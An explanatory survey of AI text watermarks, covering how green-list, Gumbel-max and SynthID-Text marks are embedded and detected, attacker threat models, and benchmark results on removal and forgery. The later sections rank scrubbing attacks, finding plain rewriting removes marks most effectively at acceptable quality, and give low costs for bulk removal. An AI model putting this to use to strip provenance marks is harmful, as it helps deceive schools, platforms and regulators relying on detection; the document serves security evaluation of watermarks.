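# Threat Models for Black-Box Removal of AI Text Watermarks

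## How a text watermark is written and detected

A text watermark is a pattern in the word choices of AI-generated text that readers cannot see but software can detect. The company running the language model creates the pattern as the model writes, using a secret number called the key. Anyone with the key can run a passage through a detector, which scores how closely the words follow the pattern and compares the score with a threshold. Because the watermark is in the words themselves, it is copied when someone pastes the text elsewhere, whereas signed metadata, the kind of label an image file can carry, is not.

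People want such a test to learn a text's provenance, meaning where it came from. In his November 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, gave the examples of students handing in machine-written essays, propagandists flooding blogs with comments, and people imitating someone's writing style to incriminate them. He observed that most misuses depend on hiding the model's part in them. Developers also want to keep synthetic text out of the data they use to train the next model.

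OpenAI built a prototype of Aaronson's watermark but never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers to a competitor, according to Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*. Google has marked the text of its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic followed with the Claude models it released after 2 August 2026, the day the European Union's marking rules took effect, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). Each company's watermark is one part of a provenance scheme, which is everything a provider uses to let others establish where content came from, including marks, detectors, logs and the rules for using them.

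A watermark's value as evidence depends on what an attacker can do. An attacker may be able only to rewrite the text, may also be able to query the model or the detector, or may switch to another model. Judging any of these attacks requires knowing how the pattern gets into the text and what the detector adds up.

### Tokens, probabilities and chance

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 or more. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Sugary" is a very unlikely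 next word, while "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. If the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, a random number determines which is chosen, and a second run of the same prompt may produce the other word.

A watermark replaces that random number with one that the key holder can reproduce. The software feeds the key and the preceding h tokens (h is the context length) into a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. This output, called the seed, determines a score for every candidate token at that position. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) used only the previous token, so h = 1. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced SynthID-Text, used h = 4.

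Because the seed changes with the context, the watermark doesn't always favour the same words. "Grey" may be favoured after one run of four tokens but not after another. The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. At each position in the text, it recomputes the seed from the key and the preceding tokens, then looks up the score of the token that appears there.

### The green-list method

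In the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software uses the seed at every step to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. It then adds a constant δ to every green token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) and samples as usual.

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its weight by e to the power δ, about 7.4 when δ = 2. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the chance of "grey" rises from 40% to 83%. Adding δ has little effect when one word is already very likely. A red word with a probability of 99%, competing with green words that share the last 1%, is still chosen 93% of the time.

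The detector counts green tokens. A writer who has never seen the key lands on the green list about as often as its size predicts, so a text with many more green tokens than that needs an explanation. With G green tokens among T, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the denominator is the standard deviation. With T = 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, an unmarked text has about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or 6.1. A text with 90 has a surplus of 40 and scores z = 6.5. If the threshold is 4, the detector flags every text with 75 green tokens or more. To avoid detection, an editor has to reduce the count from 90 to 74 without being able to see which tokens are green.

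If z follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 4 by chance about three times in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried that threshold on 500 texts of 200 tokens from a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The marked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, well above the roughly 128 needed to reach the threshold, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Nearly all the misses were texts in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reciting something it had memorised. When the researchers excluded the quarter of the texts with the least choice, the detector caught all 375 that remained.

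The drawback of the green list is that the model no longer writes from its own probabilities. A larger δ makes the watermark stronger but also raises perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found this trade-off when they plotted watermark strength against perplexity.

### Methods that keep the model's probabilities

Aaronson's scheme, now usually called Gumbel-max, leaves the probabilities alone and changes only how the software draws from them. As *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the seed assigns each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and gets r = 0.5, while "grey" has probability 0.4 and gets r = 0.7. Then "overcast"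 scores 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the software picks "grey".

A short calculation shows that this rule preserves the model's 60/40 split. For a token of probability p, the value r^(1/p) falls below any given x between 0 and 1 with probability x^p. So the value for "grey" has density 0.4·x^(−0.6) at x, and the value for "overcast" lies below x with probability x^0.6. Their product is 0.4 for every x, so the rule picks "grey" 40% of the time across all possible keys. The same cancellation works for any number of candidates.

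To detect the watermark, the key holder recomputes r for each token in the text and sums −log(1 − r), using the natural logarithm. An unmarked token adds 1 on average, so 200 of them total about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. A marked token tends to have a high r, because a high r made the model more likely to choose it. Where the model had two equally likely candidates, the chosen token adds 1.5 on average. After 200 such choices the total would be about 300, which is seven standard deviations above the unmarked average and very unlikely to be chance. Where the model had only one candidate, the average stays at 1, so the token adds no evidence.

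SynthID-Text achieves the same result with a knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues describe a version with three rounds. The software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, repeats allowed, and sorts them into pairs. The seed gives every token a score of 0 or 1 for the first round, and the higher-scoring token in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The second and third rounds each use new scores, and the software adds the final winner to the text. Most of their experiments used 30 rounds. Drawing candidates for that many rounds would take about a billion per token, so in practice the software computes how each round changes the probabilities. The detector averages the scores of the text's tokens over all positions and rounds, which comes to about 0.5 for unmarked text.

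A marked text scores further above 0.5 the more often the two entrants in a match differ. The winner scores 1 half the time if they are the same token and three-quarters of the time if they differ, because then it scores 1 unless both have a 0. If C is the chance that two draws give the same token, the winner of a first-round match scores 1 with probability 1/2 + (1 − C)/4. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, use this formula for the strength of the signal. For the 60/40 choice, C is 0.52 and the winner scores 1 in 62% of cases. Later rounds add less, because each round leaves less choice for the next. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that the signal per layer drops in this way for every existing watermark that stacks layers while keeping the model's distribution.

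Matches between two entrants preserve the model's probabilities because, averaged over all keys, neither of two different tokens has an advantage. Dathathri and colleagues also describe matches with more than two entrants, which give a stronger mark but distort the probabilities.

The qualification "over all keys" matters because a provider does not draw a new key for every word. Under one fixed key, the same four preceding tokens favour the same words every time. Within a single response this can trap the text in loops, so SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if its context has already occurred in that response. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) altered the open-source version so that contexts in the prompt also counted as used, and the mark then vanished at the word following a passage that the model had copied from its prompt. A fixed key also makes different responses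 to the same prompt more alike.

Readers don't seem to notice the watermark. Google served watermarked and unwatermarked text to Gemini users and compared feedback on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

### False positives and the length of the text

A detector's false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly flags, and its detection rate is the share of marked texts that it correctly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, a university that checks 10,000 essays by honest students will wrongly flag about 100 of them. At three in 100,000, it should expect to wrongly flag fewer than one.

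These rates come from formulas that treat tokens as independent draws, but real text repeats phrases. A threshold of z = 2.33 should give 1% false positives, but it gave 2.07% when *ChainMark* (2026) tested its own watermark, which uses a similar kind of score. For the green-list method, *ChainMark* needed thresholds from 2.34 to 2.77, depending on the model, to get a 1% rate on actual unmarked text. A provider therefore has to calibrate its detector on large amounts of unmarked writing. SynthID-Text can also use a scoring function trained on examples. *TextSeal* (2026) instead uses a z-test much like the green-list one, because a false positive in a legal or regulatory setting can amount to a wrongful accusation.

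A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text, because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the text's length while the chance fluctuation grows only with its square root. With the 45% share of green tokens from the worked example, a text of 50 tokens scores 3.3 and passes as unmarked. The score reaches the threshold of 4 at about 75 tokens and is 13 at 800. *TTMark* (2026) likewise reports that the detection rate for SynthID-Text rose from 71.8% at 200 tokens to 92.9% at 400, and from 50.3% to 80.1% under the tightest limit on false positives. Aaronson estimated that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal for the OpenAI prototype.

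The detector can also return no verdict when the score falls in the doubtful range. Dathathri and colleagues tested such a rule, which keeps error rates down but leaves some texts undecided.

### Text that leaves little choice

Every method described here requires more than one acceptable next token. Researchers measure this choice as entropy, which is zero when the next token is certain. As Anthropic points out, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called" has one correct continuation, "Principia", so no method can embed a watermark there.

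The tournament formula shows how quickly the evidence for a watermark weakens as the model becomes more certain of each token. If a text consisted entirely of 60/40 choices, a test using only the first round would need about 280 tokens to reach z = 4. If the model were 99% sure of every token, the winner would score 1 in about 50.5% of cases, and the same test would need more than 160,000 tokens. A test using all 30 rounds does much better, but it is still limited by how little choice the model has between tokens.

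Code is the extreme case in practice, because a program breaks if a term is wrong, so the model has few choices of wording that could carry a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, and the detector did little better than guessing on generated code. Short factual answers also leave the model few choices. When a model proofreads a draft, nearly all the words are the writer's, and only the few corrections can carry the watermark. A translation can carry a full watermark because the model chooses every word.

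The shortage may also grow as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer candidates for the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further.

### What the detector's answer means

A score above the threshold is evidence that a particular provider's model was involved in producing the text. It does not show whether the model wrote the text or heavily edited it, or who submitted or endorsed it.

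A score below the threshold supports a much weaker conclusion than one above it, and it does not show that a human wrote the text. Delbianco and colleagues list four kinds of text that score below the threshold: human writing, the output of other companies' models, output that the same provider generated without the mark, and text from which someone has removed the mark. Short texts and code can also score below it when the mark is present but too faint to detect.

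Removal, also called scrubbing, means changing a watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it while the text stays useful. Forgery, or spoofing, means making the detector flag a text that the provider's model did not write. Watermark stealing means inferring part of the watermark's pattern from many of the model's outputs. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats stealing as a preparatory step, since an attacker can use the inferred pattern for either removal or forgery.

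## What an attacker may know and have access to

Whether a watermark survives an attempt to remove it can depend on what the attacker has access to. Someone who can submit every draft to the detector knows when to stop editing, while someone with only a thesaurus has to guess. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, capabilities, budget and condition for success.

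*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026) specifies the attacker's goal, access, budget and success criterion for watermarks that a provider attaches to the meaning of a sentence or phrase. The attacker wants to bring the detector's score down to the threshold or below, and has the marked text, the published algorithm and some models of their own. The budget is a number of model calls, candidate rewrites or optimisation steps, and the paper reports how success changes as the budget grows. An attack counts as successful only if the new text also keeps enough of the original content.

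Other studies measure the attacker's budget differently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks*, look for the smallest share of tokens that an attacker must change. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, measure computing time, and their attacker needed less than seven hours on a GPU. A cap on edits suits an attacker who wants to keep the text almost intact, but it is of little use for modeling one who would accept having every sentence reworded.

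### The capabilities, one at a time

*SoK* (2024), a "systematisation of knowledge" paper (a type of survey common in computer security), has one of the fullest lists of what a watermark attacker might have. Each item is a separate question, because attackers can have almost any combination of these capabilities.

**Queries to the model.** The number of queries an attacker can make limits how much watermarked text they can collect. A reader who finds a watermarked article has one sample, while a customer can generate thousands under the same key from prompts they choose. Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker only a limited number of queries for each input and its slightly altered versions, because providers try to block users who appear to be reverse-engineering a model. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) sets no such cap. Its attacker tries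 to use few queries, which cost less than $50 in total at the ChatGPT prices of January 2024.

Jovanović and colleagues also ask whether the attacker has unwatermarked output from the same model to compare with the watermarked output. If the provider adopted watermarking late, such output is easy to get, because researchers have already published large collections of older ChatGPT and Claude responses.

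An attacker who generated a text has its prompt, but one who got the text from someone else may not. Li and colleagues tabulated what ten attacks require. Two of the five that directly edit or rewrite a text need the original prompt, as do three of the five that first infer part of the watermark's pattern. Only one attack in each group also needs the model's token probabilities.

An attacker who sees token probabilities can learn more about the watermark under some schemes than others. If the provider of a green-list scheme reports probabilities after boosting the green tokens, the attacker can use them to identify those tokens. Under Gumbel-max, the probabilities contain no information about the key, because the key affects only how the next token is sampled.

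The attacker may have no access to the detector, or may be able to get a yes or no from it, a score for the whole text, or a score for every token. A score reveals much more than a yes or no. For example, the 200-token text with 90 green tokens scores z = 6.53. Adding one word at the end raises the score to 6.64 if the word is green there and lowers it to 6.47 if it is red, but a yes-or-no detector with a threshold of 4 answers yes in both cases. For this reason, Milis and colleagues treat a detector that reports a p-value (the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high) as almost equivalent to one that scores each token. Jovanović and colleagues left exact scores out of their study because a detector that reports them would directly expose the green lists.

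In practice, providers decide who can use their watermark detectors. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection of Claude's text watermark is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, along with selected enterprises that have to check their own output. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, also describes giving access to researchers first. Anthropic plans to widen its preview, so the assumption that an attacker has no detector access may fit most attackers today but fewer next year.

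**The key and the weights.** An attacker with the key can run the detector privately and without limit. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum include this attacker as a stress test, separate from their main results. An attacker with the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run the model and the software that draws its tokens, and so can leave the watermark out.

**Another model.** Almost every removal study gives the attacker a second language model for rewriting, since anyone can download one. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas test attackers' models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters against a provider's model of 70 billion. They assume that the attacker's model writes worse than the provider's, as do Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum. If it wrote equally well, the attacker could use it to write the text from the start and would have no watermark to remove. Excluding such attackers keeps the experiments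 focused on removal, but they may still be common in practice.

### Why the method should be public

Most of these studies assume that the attacker knows how the watermark works and lacks only the key. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century military cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A method is hard to keep secret because engineers change jobs, companies publish papers and regulators ask for documentation. A provider can also replace a leaked key far more easily than a leaked design.

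Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, argue that it is "not a pessimistic assumption" that an attacker knows how a text watermark works. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all explained their methods, though the keys remain secret. Anthropic, for instance, has said that Claude uses a version of Google DeepMind's published SynthID-Text method. Outsiders can also identify an undisclosed scheme with a few queries.

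Designers still have to decide what counts as the key. Carmona and colleagues propose a watermark that chooses its green list according to the grammar of the previous sentence. They publish the grammar rules and the way sentences are grouped, and keep secret only the random number used to generate the lists. An attacker can tell when the list changes but not which tokens are on it. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum treat more as secret in a family of watermarks based on sentence meaning, including both the trained model that turns sentences into coordinates and the way the provider divides up the resulting space. A provider can replace a random number instantly, but would have to retrain the model to replace it.

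Unlike an old password, an old watermark key must stay in use after it is replaced, because the provider needs it to recognise text it has already produced. *SoK* notes that extra keys slow the detector and raise its false positive rate. If a detector tries ten independent keys at a false positive rate of 1% each, it will wrongly flag about 9.6% of unmarked texts unless the provider tightens the threshold for each key.

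Some attack studies, including Zhang and colleagues' and *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025), assume an attacker who does not know the scheme. This is a cautious assumption for showing that an attack works, because an attacker who knows the scheme could do the same. A claim that a watermark is safe should instead assume that the attacker knows the scheme. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their attacker cannot carry out watermark stealing, partly because it requires knowledge of the scheme. The large providers have now published their methods, so only query limits and the design of the scheme still protect them from stealing.

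An attacker who designs the attack around a known scheme is adaptive. The term "non-adaptive" is less settled. For Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, a non-adaptive attacker does not know the algorithm. *PURA* (2026), which proposes a watermark that can carry a short message, allows a non-adaptive attacker to know everything except the key, as long as the attacker makes only generic edits that don't use that knowledge. Both attackers may make the same edits, but only the result in *PURA* would apply to someone who knows the scheme and still makes generic edits.

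### One word for several attackers

"Black-box" usually means that an attacker can query the model and rewrite its output, but cannot see the weights, the internal scores or the key. Jovanović and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who receives only complete responses from the model through the provider's interface. The definition does not specify whether the attacker can also query the detector, and Jovanović and colleagues state that separately. Other researchers use "black-box" for quite different situations.

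| Study | Term | Access to the model | Access to the detector | Knows the scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | Black-box | Complete responses | None, or yes/no answers; stated separately | Yes |
| Diaa, Aremu and Lukas | No-box | None | Stated separately | Stated separately |
| Diaa, Aremu and Lukas | Black-box | Queries through the provider's interface | Stated separately | Stated separately |
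| Diaa, Aremu and Lukas | White-box | The model's weights | Stated separately | Stated separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Black-box | Output text, with limited queries per input | None, or limited queries per input | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Black-box | Only the marked text | None | No |
| Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum | No-box | Only the marked text | None | Yes; only adaptive attackers use it |
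| Milis and colleagues | No-box | Not part of the term | None | Not part of the term |
| Milis and colleagues | Black-box | Not part of the term | Yes/no answers | Not part of the term |
| Milis and colleagues | Gray-box | Not part of the term | A p-value for the text | Not part of the term |
| Milis and colleagues | White-box | Not part of the term | A score for every token | Not part of the term |

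The black-box attacker of Cheng and colleagues has no more access than the no-box attacker of Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, and knows less. Milis and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can check every draft against the detector, which Cheng and colleagues rule out. Comparing success rates across these papers by label would therefore mean comparing attackers with different powers. In work on images, *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) uses white-box, grey-box and black-box to describe how closely the attacker's encoder, the network that turns a picture into tokens, resembles the verifier's.

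Papers also use "online" to mean different things. For Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, an online attacker can query the detector. In the table by Li and colleagues, "online" describes the two stealing attacks that send specially built queries to the model.

Diaa, Aremu and Lukas use the clearest convention. They use "no-box", "black-box" and "white-box" to describe access to the provider's model, and they state access to the detector and knowledge of the algorithm separately. Their main attacker is no-box, has no access to the detector and knows the algorithm. They chose this attacker because a watermark that fails against someone with so little access will also fail against someone with more.

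Even a clearly labeled threat model can include more access than the attack needs. Zhang and colleagues allow their weaker attacker a limited number of queries to the model, but their basic attack only makes random changes to a text the attacker already has, so it would work equally well for someone with no access to the model.

### A student, an editor and a rewriting firm

A student might ask Claude for an essay and paste the answer into another company's chatbot to have it reworded. The student has the prompt, the watermarked text and accounts with both services, but not the watermark key. The student also can't query Anthropic's detector, although the school may qualify for access as an educational organisation. This access makes the student a black-box attacker, but because the student asked for only one answer, a test against a no-box attacker better predicts whether the watermark will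 survive.

The second chatbot may write as good an essay as Claude, whereas most removal studies assume that the attacker has only a weaker model. It may also add a watermark. Anthropic points out that another company's watermark would use a different key and perhaps a different method, so Anthropic's detector could not find it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that OpenAI would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks, so whether the reworded essay has a watermark could depend on where the student lives. A school that also checks with the second company may still catch a student who removes Claude's watermark this way. A threat model for schools therefore has to name every detector the school can use. If the student had asked Claude to do the rewording, the new text would have had Claude's watermark again, because Claude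 would have chosen the words.

An editor may use Claude for a first draft and then rewrite most of it without meaning to hide anything. Kirchenbauer and colleagues define adversarial behaviour as any effort to remove the watermark by someone using machine-generated text, which excludes this editor. The detector receives only the words, so it cannot distinguish the editor from an attacker. Like the non-adaptive attacker in *PURA*, the editor changes the text without regard to how the watermark works, so tests against that attacker also show how often honest revision destroys the watermark.

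Ordinary editing may often remove a watermark without anyone trying to conceal anything. Rijo reported that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words have changed. At that rate, it would miss five out of six lightly rewritten passages. Anthropic doubts whether a text still counts as AI-generated once someone has replaced every word. For a regulator who wants machine-written text labelled, an edited article that goes undetected is therefore at most a gap in coverage. *SoK* argues that a watermark that is easy to remove can still be useful, because most users will never try. Its example is a developer filtering AI-generated images out of training data, where the people who posted the images lose nothing if the filter catches them.

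A firm might order 10,000 product reviews of 500 tokens each from a watermarked model and pay a contractor to reword them. Cheng and colleagues put the cost of their attack at $0.88 per million tokens, so rewording the whole batch would cost $4.40. An attack tuned to a particular watermarking scheme also needs some preparation, which Diaa, Aremu and Lukas price at $10 or less. That might deter a student, but spread over this batch it comes to at most a tenth of a cent per review.

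Scale also changes what the attackers have. A limit on queries per input does not constrain the firm, because every review is a new input. The contractor looks like a no-box attacker because they never query the watermarked model, but they have 10,000 marked texts, which Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum explicitly assume their no-box attacker lacks. The contractor is closer to the attacker of Carmona and colleagues, who has marked text from the model, ordinary text of the same kind and a language model. If the firm placed the orders on the contractor's instructions, a threat model should treat the two as a single black-box attacker. The firm might also have the detector, if it is one of the enterprises that Anthropic admits to the preview to check their own output.

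The firm is more exposed than the student because its reviews can be tested together. Suppose the rewriting leaves 27% of tokens green where chance predicts 25%. One review of 500 tokens then scores z = 1.03, far below a threshold of 4, but a hundred such reviews pooled together (50,000 tokens) score 10.3. To pool them, the shopping site would have to know that the reviews came from one source. The detector would also need an accurate figure for the share of green tokens in genuine reviews, because pooling magnifies a small error in that figure as much as it magnifies the watermark.

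## When removing a watermark counts as a successful attack

Researchers who study watermark removal count an attack as successful only if the changed text also meets a condition called a quality bar. Without one, deleting an essay or replacing it with a different one would count as a success, though neither helps a person who wanted to use that essay. Researchers use three main kinds of quality bar. An answer bar requires only that the new text respond to the prompt as well as the old one did. A meaning bar requires it to keep the same content, and a wording bar requires it to keep nearly the same words.

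### How the bar changes who succeeds

The answer bar suits an attacker who doesn't need to keep a particular text. A firm that orders product reviews in bulk, for example, doesn't mind if a review of a kettle ends up praising the handle instead of the spout. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tests a well-known attack of this type, which makes one edit after another and keeps any result that scores well enough for quality, even if the meaning drifts far from the original. An attacker with an unwatermarked model as good as the watermarked one can meet this bar by generating a new answer, so Harel-Canada and colleagues, like most researchers who study removal, assume a much weaker attacker.

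A new answer to the same prompt would usually differ too much in meaning from the watermarked text to count as a successful attack. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) compared texts using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. Unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. A watermarked text and its paraphrase scored 0.63 on average, while two answers that the model wrote to the same prompt scored 0.13.

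Researchers choose how much of the original meaning a rewrite must keep for the attack to count as a success. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum show two rewritten passages that both evaded their detectors. One kept 96.7% of the original content and the other 85%, so only the first met their 90% threshold, though both would have met a threshold of 80%.

Some designers build the meaning bar into the watermark. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes a watermark meant to survive paraphrasing but disappear when someone inserts hate speech or reverses the sentiment, so that nobody can attribute the altered text to the provider. If an attacker turns a positive review into a hostile one and the watermark disappears, it has worked as intended. Under the answer bar, the same edit could count as a successful removal.

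*Look It Up* (2026) counts a removal as successful only if the attacker changes at most 10% of the tokens, on the grounds that a thorough rewrite comes close to generating a new text. This limit makes a watermark look much stronger. Milis and colleagues tested four watermarks against attackers with no access to the detector. Rephrasing the whole text with a small language model removed the watermark from 70–95% of texts, depending on the watermark, while replacing 10% of the words removed it from 1.5–34%. A student would accept a rephrased essay, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for a school.

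### MarkSec: measuring removal and quality together

*MarkSec*, published in September 2026, tests attacks on watermarks with a single measure that combines watermark removal and text quality. Li and colleagues ran five general rewriting or editing attacks on the output of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 100 prompts each from collections of web text, general instructions and book reports. The tests produced 26,096 attacked texts, and they calibrated every detector to a target false positive rate of 1%.

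The six watermark families covered include the green-list method and two variants of it: Unigram, which keeps the same green list throughout, and SIR, which bases the list on the meaning of the preceding text. UW and DIP use the key to shift probability between tokens while trying to preserve the model's overall distribution. The sixth is SynthID-Text.

None of the five attacks queries the detector. Plain rewriting has an ordinary language model reword the whole text, and a second attack does this with a model built for paraphrasing. Targeted rewriting, the method of Cheng and colleagues, changes only the passages that look most likely to contain the watermark. The remaining two make small edits, one by searching through many candidate changes and the other by using the provider's token probabilities to choose which words to replace.

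Li and colleagues report two success rates. Raw removal is the share of initially flagged texts that the detector no longer flags after the attack. The joint rate is the share of all attacked texts that lost the watermark and scored at least 3 out of 5 from Prometheus, a language model trained to grade writing. The table gives averages for the web-text prompts, calculated from Li and colleagues' rates for each model and watermark.

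| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the text and a model of their own | Raw removal | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted rewriting | Nothing | 90.3% | 50.8% |
| Plain rewriting | Nothing | 86.9% | 69.3% |
| Word edits guided by token probabilities | The prompt and the token probabilities | 84.8% | 28.7% |
| Paraphrasing model | Nothing | 81.5% | 58.8% |
| Search through small edits | The prompt | 78.6% | 36.1% |

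Targeted rewriting removes the most watermarks, but plain rewriting has the highest joint rate of removal and acceptable quality for each of the six families. The two attacks that need extra information have the lowest joint rates. On SynthID-Text, with two of the models, the word edits removed the mark from 186 of 191 flagged texts, but only 49 of those 186 were good enough to pass. Plain rewriting removed it from 178 of 192, and 170 passed. One likely reason is that a model rewording a whole text can keep its sentences consistent, which is harder when the attacker changes isolated words.

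Li and colleagues also tried pass marks of 2 and 4. Plain rewriting had a larger lead at stricter pass marks. Its lead over the next-best attack grew from 12 percentage points at a pass mark of 2 to 24.5 at 4 on SynthID-Text, and from 2 points to 6 on the green-list method. The exception was Qwen with SynthID-Text, where targeted rewriting was slightly ahead at 3 (87% to 85%) and slightly behind at 4 (76% to 78%).

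The joint rate is less useful for ranking watermarks because its denominator includes texts that the detector missed before any attack. On web text, the SynthID-Text detector initially flagged 192 of 200 texts, and plain rewriting reached a joint rate of 85%. On general instructions, the detector flagged only 113 of 200. Plain rewriting removed the mark from 112 of them, and 104 of those passed, for a joint rate of 52%. The attack was at least as effective as on web text, but it had fewer marks to remove. In the extreme case, SIR's detector flagged almost none of the general-instruction texts before any attack, so every attack had a joint rate of zero, which might be misread as showing that SIR was unbeatable.

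Prompt format also affects the results. For the green-list method, joint rates were 16 to 21 points higher on a chat-tuned version of Qwen than on its base version when each used its normal prompt format. Without the chat format, the difference was only 2 to 12 points.

### Attacks that use stolen information

Li and colleagues also tested five attacks that begin with watermark stealing. They ran each attack on four versions of the green-list method and compared its joint rate with that of the best general attack, which was the paraphrasing model in all four cases. A stealing attack had the higher joint rate in only two of the 20 comparisons. It was the same attack both times, ahead by 13 points and 3 points, and on the other two versions it was behind by 3 points or less.

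The other four failed for different reasons. The attack by Jovanović and colleagues removed 75% to 88% of the marks, close to the paraphrasing model's rate, but it often damaged the text, so its joint rate was between 41% and 53%. Another attack preserved quality very well but removed the mark from fewer than half the texts, and it took 40 to 46 hours to process 100 of them. A third removed nothing when the context length was 3, but its default setup assumed a context length of 1, so the test setup may explain this result better than any weakness in the attack.

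These results cover one watermark family and one model, and the attacks did not all have the same resources. Still, they suggest that knowing part of the pattern helps an attacker little in removing the watermark if general paraphrasing already works well.

Stolen information mattered more for forgery, where a detector might accept a text that no reader would. In one attack, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forged texts as watermarked, and 47% to 64% of them also reached the passing score of 3. Paraphrasing alone cannot forge a watermark, because rewording a text that never had one does not add it.

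### How researchers score quality

Similarity scores are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can miss serious damage. On Qwen's SynthID-Text outputs, plain rewriting had an average BERTScore of 0.917 and a Prometheus grade of 4.25. The word edits had a BERTScore of 0.862, only slightly lower, and a grade of 1.97. They also scored 0.791 on P-SP, another similarity measure. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) gives 0.78 as the average for paraphrases written by people, so on P-SP alone the damaged texts would pass as normal paraphrases. Part of the explanation is that Li and colleagues included the prompt in both texts when it was available, and identical passages raise the score. (These BERTScores are not on the same scale as the 0.63 in *WoE Wrote It?*.)

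A text can also be cut substantially and still receive a high similarity score. In one removal that Milis and colleagues present as successful, an answer about American football shrank from 333 words to 207. They report distortion alongside the success rate but do not use it to decide whether an attack succeeded.

Model judges read text more like a person would, but they often disagree with people. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected human verdicts on 795 edited texts and tested how well automatic judges reproduced them. When GPT-4 Turbo graded the texts using the Prometheus method, people thought about a quarter of those it approved had become worse. GPT-4o fine-tuned on the human verdicts was the best judge overall, but about a quarter of its approvals were also wrong. Newer models may judge better, but the Prometheus model that Li and colleagues used also dates from 2024. These errors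 do the most harm when an attack consults the judge after every edit, because they accumulate. When people reviewed the attacked texts in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study, the average success rate fell from 26% to 10%.

Li and colleagues checked some of their own outputs for this problem using simple rules and an AI-assisted review. They found 254 invalid texts, including 19 that were empty or contained only punctuation. Twenty of the 254 had counted as successes at a pass mark of 3. Excluding them did not change which attack ranked first, but the review examined only 251 texts individually, and no independent human graded any of them.

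Human graders are slow and expensive, and their ratings depend on what they are asked. In *Perturb Your Data*, four people rated 54 paraphrased documents separately for meaning, structure and tone. All three averages exceeded 4 out of 5, but structure scored lowest, partly because the paraphrasing model sometimes lost the layout of online conversations. Graders asked for a single "quality" score might have missed this.

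A success criterion that compares the new text only with the watermarked text will also pass a faithful rewrite of poor text, even though the rewrite will be poor too.

### Is a completely rewritten text still AI-generated?

Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite, with every word replaced, will remove Claude's watermark, but says it is then "arguable" whether the text is still AI-generated. If it isn't, not flagging it is the correct result, and the rewrite is not an attack. This fits how the watermark works, since it shows who chose the words.

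Anthropic's support article fits this view less well. It lists heavily edited, paraphrased and translated text among the examples of Claude-generated content that may not carry a detectable mark.

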